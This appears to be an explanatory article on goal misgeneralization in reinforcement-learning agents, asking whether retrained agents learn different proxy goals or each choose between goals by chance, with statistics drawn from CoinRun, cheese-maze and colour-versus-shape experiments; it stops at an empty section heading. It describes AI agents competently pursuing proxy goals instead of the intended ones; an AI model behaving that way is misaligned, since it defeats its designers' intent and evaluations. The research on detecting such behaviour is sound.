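# Do Retrained Agents Learn Different Goals, or Does Each Agent Choose Between Goals at Random?

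## What does a split between two goals leave undecided?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, usually a neural network that picks actions, by rewarding it for what it achieves in an environment. The reward represents the goal the designer has in mind, called the intended goal. Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an agent moved to an environment unlike the one it trained in keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a different goal. An incompetent agent, by contrast, gets stuck or flails. The different goal is typically a proxy goal, which earned the same or nearly the same reward as the intended goal in training and diverges from it only in the test.

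Training also involves chance, because the network starts from random weights and is given its training material in a random order. A number called the seed determines both, so changing only the seed produces a different agent. Suppose a laboratory trains many agents with different seeds, tests them in situations where the two goals require different behavior, and finds that they pursued the proxy goal in 60% of the test episodes. This could mean that 60% of the agents learned the proxy goal and the rest learned the intended one, that every agent tends to pursue the proxy goal in 60% of its episodes, or some mixture of the two.

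### The first demonstrations

Koch, Langosco and colleagues gave the first explicit demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Rohin Shah had proposed the name, which they adopted in a 2022 revision. They named three preconditions. The training environment has to be varied enough for the agent to acquire robust skills, some proxy has to correlate with the reward during training, and the proxy and the reward have to diverge in the test. Their environments came from Procgen, a set of arcade-like games in which a program generates every level, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising moves.

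In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded for reaching a coin at the far right. When Koch and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, picking up the coin only when it happened to run into it. When the agent could pass through the end wall, it kept moving right and went through all 114 times it reached the wall, so "reach the end" doesn't quite describe its behavior either. The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, had assigned the highest value to the spot just before the wall.

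The maze experiments come closer to testing preference. In one, a piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. In the test it could be anywhere, and the agent still went to the corner. A second maze experiment removed position as a cue. In the 2022 version, the agent trained on a yellow line in random places and was then tested on levels with a yellow gem and a red line, so it could match the training object's colour or shape, but not both. Excluding cases where the agent had to cross the red line, it took the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). If the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, colour was the proxy. A test episode like this, in which the agent can go to either goal first, is a choice test.

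A proxy does not have to match the reward perfectly. In Keys and Chests, the agent earned reward for opening chests. Each chest used up a key, and there were twice as many chests as keys. Koch and colleagues then reversed the ratio, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them.

Koch and colleagues say an agent has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict what it does. They don't assume that the network represents the goal internally. If an agent takes the gem in 95 tests out of 100, "it goes for yellow things" is a good predictor of its behavior. But if it takes the gem in only 60 out of 100, the same description predicts its choices little better than a coin toss, unless something in the layout of the maze explains the other 40.

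So it matters which agents' choices make up a percentage, and the published figures do not show this. Koch and colleagues mention multiple random seeds, but neither their text nor their appendix gives the number of agents behind any figure. The n of 102 is most naturally read as a count of episodes. One training run took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, which may have kept the number of agents small.

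The 89% could represent 91 episodes in which an agent chose the gem and 11 in which it chose the line. If a single agent played all 102, the result can't show what retraining would do. If six agents played 17 episodes each, the 11 exceptions could all belong to one agent that mostly prefers lines, or they could be spread across all six. These two possibilities lead to quite different predictions about the next training run.

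Koch and colleagues attributed the direction of the choice to inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to favour some solutions over others. That plausibly explains why the gem won, but it is less helpful in explaining the cases where it didn't, since a bias may push every agent equally far or may only make one kind of agent more common. Later work on mazes gives reason to take both possibilities seriously. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one agent trained with cheese in the corner and found that it went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others, so a single agent can produce a split. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) retrained a maze agent, changing only the seed, and obtained agents with different preferences.

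### Three populations with one pooled rate

An agent's proxy rate is the probability that it pursues the proxy goal on a randomly drawn test level. The pooled rate is the share of all agents' test episodes in which the agent pursued the proxy goal. The next example uses three invented populations of agents, each with an expected pooled rate of 0.60.

In population A every agent has a proxy rate of 0.60. Retraining changes nothing of interest.

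In population B, 60% of the agents have a proxy rate of 0.95 and the other 40% have a rate of 0.075. The average rate is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.075 = 0.57 + 0.03 = 0.60.

In population C, the agents' rates follow a Beta(3,2) distribution, a smooth curve between 0 and 1 with density 12*p*²(1 − *p*) at rate *p*. Its mean is 3/(3 + 2) = 0.60. It has a single peak, at two thirds, and the agents vary continuously rather than forming separate groups. About 64% of them have rates between 0.4 and 0.8, and about 31% have rates below one half, which means they lean towards the intended goal.

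Suppose a researcher trains 100 agents from one of these populations and tests each one once, on its own randomly drawn level, recording its choice as "proxy" or "intended". Before the test, the chance that any one agent chooses "proxy" is the average proxy rate over all the agents that training might have produced, which is 0.60 in A, B and C. Because the agents are independent, a particular list of results with *k* proxy choices among *n* agents has probability 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(*n* − *k*) in all three populations. The number of proxy choices among 100 agents therefore has the same expected value, 60, and the same standard deviation, 4.9, in each population.

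Although population B is so divided, its total is no more erratic than the others, because the average of a single yes-or-no result determines its whole distribution. Each possible data set has the same probability under all three populations, so no statistical test can separate them, and the data should not change anyone's prior opinion about which is the right one. Testing a hundred thousand agents would estimate the 0.60 very precisely but would not help identify the population. The populations differ only in how results from the same agent are related, which can't be observed with one result per agent.

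### A mean over seeds

Most experiments test each agent many times. The problem is that reports usually average each agent's results and then give only the average across agents.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) vary how rare "distinguishing" levels are in training. These are levels where some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal does badly on the intended goal. The paper proves that when such levels are rare enough, a policy can be close to optimal in training and still pursue the proxy goal wherever the two goals conflict. The theorem shows that such a policy is possible, but it doesn't determine which policy a given training run will find, and that can depend on the random seed.

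Their remedy is to train the agent to minimize regret, the shortfall from the best achievable return. An adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and for an agent that ignores the cheese, those are the levels with the cheese away from the corner. In their version of the corner maze, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced agents that misgeneralized until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese away from the corner. The regret-based methods avoided this misgeneralization with only 1% of such levels.

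Abdel Sadek and colleagues computed each agent's average return on 256 distinguishing levels, then plotted the mean over seeds with a band of one standard error. They used eight seeds for the corner maze and three for one follow-up with longer training. This summary is sensible for comparing training methods, which was their purpose, but a mean return halfway between success and failure could mean that half of the agents learned to go to the cheese, or that every agent goes to it about half the time. They also mapped the first of the eight agents separately, on 122 levels that differed only in the position of the cheese. Some of these maps have blind spots, cheese positions that the agent handles badly while it copes with others, so at least part of the variation is within single agents.

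The standard error gives some information about how much the agents differ, more than the mean alone does. With eight agents and 256 choice tests each, the standard error of the mean proxy rate would typically be about 0.01 in population A, 0.07 in C and 0.15 in B. A reader who knows the number of seeds can calculate the spread among the agents from the standard error.

The standard error has two limitations. It shrinks as the number of seeds grows, however much the agents differ, so with 800 agents the standard error for B would be about 0.015, and the narrow band would look like agreement. It also doesn't show how the agents' rates are distributed. If half of the agents had a proxy rate of 0.40 and half had a rate of 0.80, the mean and expected spread would be the same as in C, so a plot of means and standard errors would look much the same for two distinct types as for a smooth continuum.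 Telling them apart would require the individual agents' rates, which this kind of plot leaves out.

### Two accounts of the split

Both pure accounts can be put as recipes for generating data. Let *q* be the pooled rate.

On the first account, training gives each agent one goal at random, the proxy goal with probability *q* and the intended goal otherwise, and the agent pursues that goal in every later episode. Its proxy rate is therefore either 1 or 0, and testing the same agent again always gives the same result.

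On the second account, each agent chooses at random in every episode, going to the proxy goal with probability *q* independently of what it did before. All agents therefore have the same proxy rate, *q*, and an agent's record doesn't help predict its next choice once the pooled rate is known.

Both accounts are extreme cases of one model with two steps. Training first gives each agent a proxy rate *p*, drawn from a distribution with mean *q*. Each test then comes out "proxy" with probability *p*. In the first account every agent's rate is 0 or 1, and in the second every agent's rate is *q*. Population A fits the second account exactly. B is close to the first, though its agents sometimes go against their habit, and C is well between the two. Real populations may fall anywhere in between. The model doesn't require agents to choose at random. Test levels are drawn at random, so an agent whose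 choice is fully determined by the layout of the maze would still have a proxy rate between 0 and 1.

In practice, the two possibilities differ in how much testing can achieve. Suppose a developer tests every agent and keeps only those that chose the intended goal each time. The table gives the chance that one of the remaining agents goes to the proxy goal in its next episode, on the same kind of levels.

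| Population | Before any test | After passing 1 test | After passing 10 tests | Share of agents that pass 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.01% |
| B | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.075 | 18% |
| C | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.1% |

In B, one test removes most of the danger and ten remove nearly all the agents that prefer the proxy goal, so the developer can retrain a few times and keep a good agent. In C, testing helps slowly, and the developer has to discard almost every agent. In A, testing is useless. About one agent in ten thousand passes ten tests, by luck, and it is just as likely as any other to go to the proxy goal the next time. Developers can therefore find a stable preference before an agent goes into use, but a varying one remains a risk in every agent the training procedure produces, and changing the procedure is more promising. Koch and colleagues did that in CoinRun by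 placing the coin at random in between 2% and 11% of the training levels, and the agents ran past it less often as that share rose.

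## How is one agent's preference measured?

In the calculations so far, each test result counted as proof of which goal the agent was pursuing. A real choice test only shows which object the agent reached first, and an agent can run into an object it wasn't heading for. Estimating an agent's proxy rate therefore requires carefully designed levels, a correction for accidental collisions, and a check that the agent can still find its way around.

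### The procedure

Ramanauskas and Şimşek repeated Koch and colleagues' test with the yellow gem and the red line in simpler mazes. For each episode, the tester puts the two objects in random places in a maze that the agent did not see in training. The episode ends when the agent touches either object or after 500 steps. The objects carry different rewards, so the tester can tell from the log which one the agent reached. The tester records that object and the number of steps.

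The episode has to end when the agent reaches either object. If only the gem ended it, an agent that went straight to the line and later wandered into the gem would look like a gem-seeker. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also tested every agent on the same 1,000 levels, none of which were used in training, so two agents can't differ just because one got easier mazes. Each agent's raw share is the fraction of episodes in which it reached the proxy object first.

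### Accidental contact

Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object to find out how often agents hit an object by accident. The agent stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line. An agent that always heads for the gem should therefore reach it first in only about 80% of episodes, so the researchers treat 80% as full preference.

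In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the revised version of the 2021 paper, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used an invisible coin in the same way, to measure how often a CoinRun agent that ignores the coin would still pick it up. Agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level ran past it less often than this baseline implied, so they may have been slightly attracted to the coin. However, an agent counted as running past the coin only if it reached the end of the level, so deaths along the way could also have lowered the figure.

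The baseline makes it possible to correct the raw share. Let *g* be the share of episodes in which the agent was heading for the proxy object, which is the quantity the proxy rate describes. In those episodes the agent reaches the proxy object first 80% of the time. In the others it is heading for the intended object, and it hits the proxy object first 20% of the time. The expected raw share *s* is therefore

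*s* = 0.8*g* + 0.2(1 − *g*) = 0.2 + 0.6*g*,

and so *g* = (*s* − 0.2)/0.6.

A raw share of 0.8 gives *g* = 0.6/0.6 = 1. A raw share of 0.5 gives 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, so the correction does not change an even split. A raw share of 0.35 gives 0.15/0.6 = 0.25, so the agent was heading for the intended object three times as often as for the proxy, a stronger preference than the raw share suggests.

Accidents pull every agent's raw share towards one half, so they make agents look more alike than they are. In population B of the running example, each agent has a proxy rate of either 0.95 or 0.075. With 20% accidental contact, their expected raw shares would be 0.77 and 0.245. The gap between the two groups would be 0.6 times as large, and the variance across agents 0.36 (0.6 squared) times as large. Without the correction, we would underestimate how much retraining changes the agent.

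Epidemiologists have long had the same problem with imperfect medical tests. Rogan and Gladen, in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), showed that the frequency of positive results is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the adjustment. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, set out the general formula, which allows the two kinds of error to differ. In maze terms, let *a* be the probability that an agent heading for the proxy object reaches it first, and *b* the corresponding probability for the intended object. Then

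*g* = (*s* + *b* − 1)/(*a* + *b* − 1).

When *a* = *b* = 0.8, this is the formula above. If *a* were 0.9 and *b* stayed at 0.8, a raw share of 0.5 would give *g* = 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43. If *a* + *b* = 1, the denominator is zero and the test can't measure *g*, because the agent is equally likely to reach the proxy object first whichever object it is heading for.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 levels, a raw share of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.016. Dividing by 0.6 raises this to 0.026 for *g*, and the tester would need almost three times as many levels to bring it back down to 0.016.

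The contact rate is also an estimate, so it has its own error. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3% of 225 people tested positive for HIV and the corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that error came from the validation study, which included only 32 uninfected people. Maze episodes take little compute, so a tester can avoid this problem by running the invisible-object test on thousands of levels. Any remaining error is at least the same for all the agents, so it stretches or shrinks their distances from one half without changing their order.

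### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that the contact rate is 20% for every agent, whichever object the agent is heading for. This is a fairly strong assumption, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured the rate with one agent and one visible object.

The formula fails in one of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's own results. When tested with a red line and a blue or green one, some agents trained to reach a red line reached the red one first in more than 80% of episodes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek interpret this as avoidance and suggest that the agents may have perceived the other lines as walls. An agent that steers around the other object reaches it by accident less often than the formula assumes. A raw share of 0.9, for instance, would give *g* = 1.17, which is impossible.

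Edwards and colleagues explain that estimates fall below 0 or above 1 when the assumed error rates are incompatible with the observed share. An estimate slightly above 1 can be due to chance, since an agent with full preference will have an observed share slightly above 0.8 about half the time. With 1,000 levels, its share will rarely exceed 0.825, so a much higher share suggests that the assumed contact rate is wrong.

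Avoidance is harder to notice when the raw share is lower. If an agent never touches the other object by accident, its raw share already equals *g*. A raw share of 0.8 would then mean it headed for the proxy object in 80% of episodes, but the corrected share would be 100%. For an agent that wanders, the correction is too small, because its longer path crosses more squares, giving it more chances to hit something by accident.

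The same assumption appears in recent evaluations of language models. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the Rogan-Gladen formula to a model that judges whether pairs of items from different reviewers are similar. The model's error rates come from 164 pairs, and the paper lists as a limitation the assumption that these rates are constant across all 65,704 pairs. Maze researchers are better placed to check this assumption because they can repeat the invisible-object test with several agents, with each kind of target, and on easy and hard layouts separately.

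### Objects the agent cannot see, and levels without a choice

The correction deals only with accidents along the way, but the levels themselves can also favour one object. The most serious problem of this kind affected the original experiment with the line and the gem. The game draws each level at 512 × 512 pixels, but the agent receives a version shrunk to 64 × 64, in which one square of a large maze is two or three pixels wide. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked at 100 random levels, the line had disappeared from the agent's view in about half of them and the gem in about 20%.

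Suppose an agent has no preference between the gem and the line. When it sees only one of them, it goes to that one, and when it sees both or neither, it is equally likely to reach either first. If the objects disappear independently, it sees both on 40% of levels, only the gem on 40%, only the line on 10% and neither on 10%. It will reach the gem first on 0.20 + 0.40 + 0.05 = 65% of levels, which looks like a moderate preference for colour. An agent that always chose the line when it saw both would still reach the gem first on 45% of levels, and one that always chose the gem would do so on 85%.

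Ramanauskas and Şimşek's conclusion that the original evidence for a colour preference is "relatively weak" seems a little too harsh. On these rough figures, which leave out accidental contact, the reported 89% is well above what an agent with no preference would produce and close to what an agent with a full preference for the gem would. But because the line disappears, the percentage can't be read directly as a proxy rate.

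They removed the problem by using only 5 × 5 mazes and redrawing the objects in pure colours. The redrawing also fixed two smaller flaws. The red line had contained a few yellow pixels, and the gem had been a slightly different yellow from the line used in training.

Dead ends can leave the agent no choice. If the line lies in the only corridor that leads to the gem, the agent has to touch the line first, whichever object it is heading for. Langosco and colleagues left such levels out of their 89%. They don't mention leaving out the reverse case, in which the gem blocks the way to the line, and any such levels would have counted in favour of the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed the maze generator to produce no dead ends, so the agent could always reach either object without crossing the other.

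Mini and colleagues filtered their mazes instead. They discarded every maze without a decision square, the point where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. They also discarded mazes with the cheese in the corner region where it had been during training. Of 10,000 mazes, 5,239 remained.

An agent's choice also depends on distance. Mini and colleagues compared two mazes in which the cheese was the same straight-line distance from the decision square, but the walking path to it was much longer in one of them. The agent was far less likely to go for the cheese when the path was long. An agent's proxy rate therefore depends on the levels used to measure it, and will be higher if those levels tend to put the proxy object nearby. Random placement evens this out on average. If both objects can be moved, the tester can remove the imbalance completely by running every maze twice,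 with the objects swapped the second time. In the cheese mazes, the corner can't be moved, so the best option is to record the distances and account for them.

### No preference or no competence

A raw share of 50% can come from an agent that navigates well and goes to each object half the time, or from one that can't navigate and reaches one object or the other by accident. The correction returns *g* = 0.5 in both cases, but this is a meaningful estimate of the proxy rate only for the first agent, because the second wasn't heading for either object.

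Episode length distinguishes a capable agent with no preference from an incompetent one. In the small mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, a trained agent takes 4 steps on average to reach an object, and an agent that moves at random takes 96. The random agent usually reaches something before the 500-step limit, so counting finished episodes would hardly reveal its incompetence. Preferences alone would not distinguish two of the agents they later trained to reach a white line. Neither had a colour preference, but one was highly capable in every test and the other was much less capable when the lines were pure red, green or blue.

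The mean length can mislead when an agent gets stuck on some levels. If it takes 4 steps on 60% of levels and reaches the time limit on the other 40%, its mean is about 202 steps, twice that of random movement, while its median is 4. Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge this weakness and say that such cases were rare in practice. Reporting the median and the number of unfinished episodes alongside the mean would reveal these cases.

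An agent can finish in far fewer than 96 steps without seeing the objects. When both objects were invisible, some agents still averaged 38 steps. Ramanauskas and Şimşek don't know how, though a systematic search of the maze seems likely. Such an agent can explore well but has no basis for choosing between the objects, so it is more useful to compare an agent's length with the 4 steps taken by one that goes straight to its target.

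Unfinished episodes also affect the raw share. Langosco and colleagues saw their agent occasionally get stuck in a corner, and Mini and colleagues found mazes in which theirs reached neither the cheese nor the top right corner. Suppose an agent reaches the gem first in 480 episodes, the line in 320 and neither in 200. The gem's share is 48% of all episodes but 60% of the finished ones. The second figure describes the agent's choices better, unless the agent tends to get stuck on its way to one object in particular. In that case, dropping the unfinished episodes hides part of its preference. Publishing all three counts lets readers calculate both figures.

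When the proxy goal is a place or a direction, researchers have checked competence in other ways. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted episodes in which the agent died or got stuck on training levels separately from test episodes in which it ran past the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked that their misgeneralizing agents still earned high returns on levels where the two goals agree and scored well on the proxy goal where they conflict. Some of their test levels had no solution, so even a perfect agent would have fallen short of the maximum return. They therefore used agents trained only on levels where the goals conflict to estimate the highest return they could expect.

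## When one agent goes both ways, is it choosing at random?

An agent that navigates well can still go to the gem on some levels and to the line on others. If its proxy rate is 0.5, its actions may be partly random, so that the same maze can end either way. It may instead follow a fixed rule about the layout, such as going to the nearer object, with the gem nearer on half of the levels. The agent could also ignore the feature that distinguishes the two objects. If it goes to anything bright, whatever the colour, it will reach the gem first about half the time, because the gem is as likely as the line to be easier to reach.

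Insensitivity to colour is compatible with either of the other explanations, because chance or the layout can still determine where an agent that ignores colour ends up. A tester therefore needs to repeat a level to see whether chance matters and also swap the objects to see whether colour does.

### How chance enters an episode

At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible action. The program running the episode then either samples an action, so that one with probability 0.6 is chosen 60% of the time, or always takes the most probable one. Training relies on sampling, because an agent that never tries a less probable action can't discover that it leads to more reward. A test can use either method.

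The proxy rate can depend on how the program chooses actions from the agent's probabilities. Suppose that at every fork an agent gives probability 0.6 to the step towards the gem and 0.4 to the step towards the line, then walks on to whichever object it has turned towards. Its proxy rate is 0.60 if the program samples actions from these probabilities, but 1 if the program always takes the most probable action. The rate would also be 1 with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, so always taking the most probable action can make an almost indifferent agent look fully committed.

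In a maze, a single sampled step can determine which goal the agent reaches. The cheese mazes have no loops, so an agent that has stepped into one branch has to turn back to reach the other goal. In one maze that Mini and colleagues mapped, their agent went to the cheese when it was already nearby and otherwise headed towards the top right. If an agent behaves this way, a chance step towards the cheese also makes it more likely to keep going that way. Its destination can therefore be unpredictable even if it gives nearly all the probability to one action on nineteen steps out of twenty.

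The probability at the fork is not quite the probability of the destination, because the agent may turn back. If the network has no memory, as in the cheese maze, its action probabilities depend only on the maze and the agent's current square, and a tester can calculate the destination exactly. Suppose the agent turns towards the cheese with probability 0.6 and towards the corner with probability 0.4. One square into the cheese branch, it carries on to the cheese with probability 0.9 and otherwise returns to the fork. One square into the corner branch, it carries on with probability 0.7 and otherwise returns. Let *h* be the probability of reaching the cheese first, starting from the fork. Each return puts the agent back where it started, so

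*h* = 0.6(0.9 + 0.1*h*) + 0.4(0.3*h*) = 0.54 + 0.18*h*,

and *h* = 0.54/0.82 ≈ 0.66. A full maze needs one such equation for every open square. Mini and colleagues drew maps of their agent's action probabilities at every open square, which are the numbers these equations require.

### Running the same level again

A simpler check needs no access to the network. The tester runs the same level many times, sampling the actions again each time, and counts how often two runs end at different objects.

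If an agent with a proxy rate of 0.60 tosses the same biased coin on every level, two runs of one level disagree with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the layout fully determines its destination, the two runs never disagree. Runs on two different, randomly drawn levels disagree 48% of the time for both agents, so the tester has to repeat some levels to distinguish them. A few repeats are enough. If the tester ran ten levels twice each, the coin-tossing agent would reach the same destination in both runs of all ten levels only about once in 700 such tests.

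The test only works if the program samples actions from the network's probabilities. A network without memory that always takes its most probable action will repeat its path exactly, even if another action was almost as probable.

Most agents probably fall between these extremes. Let *r* be the probability that an agent goes to the proxy goal on one particular level. It varies from level to level, and its average is the proxy rate *p*. The within-agent variance, *p*(1 − *p*), then splits into two parts:

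*p*(1 − *p*) = variance of *r* across levels + average of *r*(1 − *r*).

The level part is the variance of *r*, which comes from differences between layouts. The sampling part is the average of *r*(1 − *r*), which remains when the layout stays the same. Two runs on the same level disagree with probability 2*r*(1 − *r*), so the sampling part is half the share of pairs of runs on the same level that disagree. The table shows both parts for three agents with a proxy rate of 0.60.

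| Agent | Same-level pairs that disagree | Level part | Sampling part |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.6 on every level | 48% | 0 | 0.24 |
| *r* = 0.9 on 62.5% of levels and 0.1 on the rest | 18% | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| *r* = 1 on 60% of levels and 0 on the rest | 0% | 0.24 | 0 |

Sampling can send an agent on a detour where it hits something by accident, which can add to the disagreement. The part of the disagreement due to sampling may therefore include some accidental collisions as well as changes of destination.

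Two runs per level are enough to estimate the split, but not how *r* is distributed. An agent that tosses a fair coin on 36% of levels and has a fixed destination on each of the others could also produce the 18% in the table. Ten runs per level would distinguish the two agents, because this one would reach the same object all ten times on about 64% of levels, compared with only about 35% for the agent in the table.

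Whether an agent chooses at random or according to the layout affects what a developer can learn from testing. In population A, every agent has a proxy rate of 0.60, so passing ten tests doesn't change an agent's chance of passing the next randomly drawn level. But if the layout determines the destination, an agent that passes a particular level once will pass it every time. A developer who knows which levels the agent will face can then check them one by one, much as one might look for the trigger behind a language model's misbehavior. If the agent chooses at random on every level, it could still fail a level it has passed before.

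Repeating levels doesn't reveal whether the agent responds to colour. An agent that always takes the nearer object makes the same choice every time, and so does one that takes the gem unless the line is at least five steps nearer. Swapping the two objects tells these agents apart, and it also evens out the objects' distances. The agent that takes the nearer object goes to the same square and reaches the other object. The agent that favours the gem follows it to its new square, unless one square is at least five steps nearer than the other.

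If the same random procedure places both objects, an agent that ignores every difference between them must have a proxy rate of 0.5. A rate of 0.60 over 1,000 levels is more than six standard errors above 0.5, so something about the objects must be influencing the agent, though it could be their size on the screen rather than their colour.

### The cheese and the corner

Mini and colleagues ran their agent once in each maze instead of repeating levels. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of the 5,239 mazes left after their filtering. They then tried to predict the outcome from the maze's layout using logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of the maze and converts the total into a probability. They fitted the model on 80% of the mazes and tested it on the rest, repeating this with ten random divisions of the data.

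Three distances predicted 82.4% of the outcomes. All had negative weights, so the agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of them was larger.

| Distance | Accuracy on its own | Accuracy of the other two without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top right square, in a straight line | 77.3% | 75.9% |
| Fork to cheese, in steps | 75.4% | 81.9% |
| Fork to cheese, in a straight line | 76.1% | 81.7% |

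The evidence is weakest for the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which has a correlation of 0.886 with the number of steps. Peli Grietzer, who did the statistics for the project, found in a second batch of 10,000 runs that leaving this distance out did not reduce accuracy. The analysis in Mini and colleagues' first write-up had a fourth predictor, the distance from the fork to the corner. Its weight had the opposite sign from what they expected, and they later dropped it as a statistical artefact.

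Mini and colleagues say that if features of the maze predict the agent's goal, this suggests the goal is "context-dependent, rather than chosen at random". The result does show that context matters. If the agent had chosen at random with the same odds in every maze, no feature could have raised prediction accuracy above 71.4% except by luck. But chance could still play a large role, since the 17.6% of predictions that were wrong could be due to sampled actions or to features missing from the model. Adding three more distances raised the accuracy to 84.1%, so the original model lacked at least a little relevant information.

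The regression's accuracy does limit how much of the agent's behavior can be due to chance. Let *m* be the probability of the less likely outcome in a given maze. Even the best possible prediction for that maze is wrong with probability *m*, so if the regression is wrong 17.6% of the time, *m* can average at most 0.176. Two runs of the same maze end differently with probability 2*m*(1 − *m*). For a given average *m*, the average of this probability is highest when *m* is the same in every maze, so it is at most 2 × 0.176 × 0.824 = 0.29. For an agent that reached the cheese with probability 0.714 in every maze, two runs would end differently 41% of the time. Sampling therefore accounts for at most seven tenths (0.29/0.41) of this agent's within-agent variance, and layout for at least three tenths.

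That is a wide range, and one run per maze can't narrow it much. Sampling probably has some effect, since Mini and colleagues complained that sampling runs from the policy "adds a lot of noise", which is partly why they turned to the maps of action probabilities.

Grietzer's impression was that closeness affects the agent smoothly, without thresholds. Another member of the project, monte m, plotted how often the agent found the cheese against the cheese's offset from the corner and saw a clear but non-linear relationship. Each point on such a plot averages over many mazes, so the plot doesn't show whether *r* itself changes gradually with distance, as it would if the agent were tossing a coin with a shifting bias. An agent with a sharp threshold would produce a similar curve if the threshold depended on other features of the maze.

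Sampling can also make an agent reach distant cheese less often even if its preference doesn't change with distance. Suppose the agent has a 98% chance of taking each step towards the cheese correctly, and one wrong step sends it to the corner for good. It would then reach cheese 5 steps away 90% of the time, and cheese 20 steps away only 67% of the time. Peli Grietzer recognised this problem, so when the researchers compared short and long paths to the cheese, they looked at the probability of the first step towards it instead of how often the agent got there. Their result shows that the layout affects the choice at the fork as well as the chance of reaching the cheese.

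The agent does respond to the cheese. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels, grids of numbers inside the network, that track where the cheese is. They replaced the values in these channels with values from a different maze and checked whether the most probable action at the fork changed. It changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

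Layout seems to influence other networks too. Mini and colleagues ran the same regression on twelve others, each trained with the cheese in a corner region of a different size. The number of steps to the cheese and the cheese's distance from the corner had negative weights in all of them.

### Choice frequencies over many objects

The cheese experiments offered each agent one kind of choice, while Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, offered their agents hundreds. They trained 12 agents to reach one object each, such as a red cross, in small random mazes. They then trained copies of each agent in a second stage, each copy on one of eight objects, which produced 96 more agents. Their main analysis of preferences uses all 108 agents.

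The tests used 24 objects, one for each combination of four colours and six shapes, which gave 276 possible pairs. For each pair, Brown and Young ran every agent for 100 episodes and recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. The agents generally responded more to shape than to colour. Agents trained on black objects, which were the same colour as the walls, hardly responded to colour at all, which is close to the insensitivity described above.

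Brown and Young wanted to know whether an agent's choices across all these pairs fit together. They used the Boltzmann choice rule, which gives each object a score *v* and sets the probability of choosing A over B to

*P*(A over B) = *e*^(*v*_A) / (*e*^(*v*_A) + *e*^(*v*_B)) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−(*v*_A − *v*_B))).

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give an even split, and with a difference of 0.41 the agent chooses the higher-scoring option 60% of the time. The rule also links choices between different pairs, because their odds multiply. If an agent chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in each case, so it must choose A over C with odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. No set of scores could describe an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

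To test the rule, Brown and Young fitted each agent's scores on three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. In 89.73% of the held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. This average covers a larger set of about 298 agents, including some that had trained with a distracting second object in the maze. It excludes pairs where the two objects' shares differed by less than 10 percentage points. The predicted frequencies were off by about 9 percentage points on average. With 100 episodes per pair, chance alone would produce an error of about 4 points when the true split is even.

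These results are good evidence that the agents' preferences are consistent from one pair to the next, but the frequencies don't show that the agents choose at random with Boltzmann probabilities. Each training episode used a new maze, with the walls, the agent and the objects in random places, and the tests apparently did too. If an agent chose A in 60 of 100 different mazes, it could have chosen at random in each one, with a 60% chance of A, or followed a fixed rule that leads to A in those 60 mazes.

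A fixed rule can even reproduce the Boltzmann formula exactly. Suppose an agent subtracts the distance to each object from the object's score and goes to the one with the higher result. It chooses A whenever A is farther away than B by less than *v*_A − *v*_B, the difference in their scores. This rule involves no chance, so the agent would make the same choice every time it repeated a maze. But the difference in distance varies from maze to maze. If it follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero, the share of mazes in which the agent goes to A equals the Boltzmann probability. Distances in small mazes won't follow that distribution exactly, but random placement makes the differences symmetric around zero, so the match could be fairly close.

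In describing the tests, Brown and Young don't say whether the program sampled the actions or took the most probable one. If it took the most probable one, all the variation between episodes came from the mazes. If it sampled, both the mazes and the sampling may have contributed. Running 50 mazes twice for each pair, with sampled actions, would take the same number of episodes as running 100 mazes once, and would give each agent 13,800 repeated mazes from which to estimate how much of the variation comes from sampling.

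The experiment is also limited in what it can show about retraining because Brown and Young used a single seed for each training sequence. They suggest that the many related sequences partly make up for this. Those sequences do help establish general patterns, such as the stronger influence of shape. But no two of the 108 agents had the same training sequence, so a difference between their preferences can't be attributed to the seed.

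## How do repeated tests show that agents differ?

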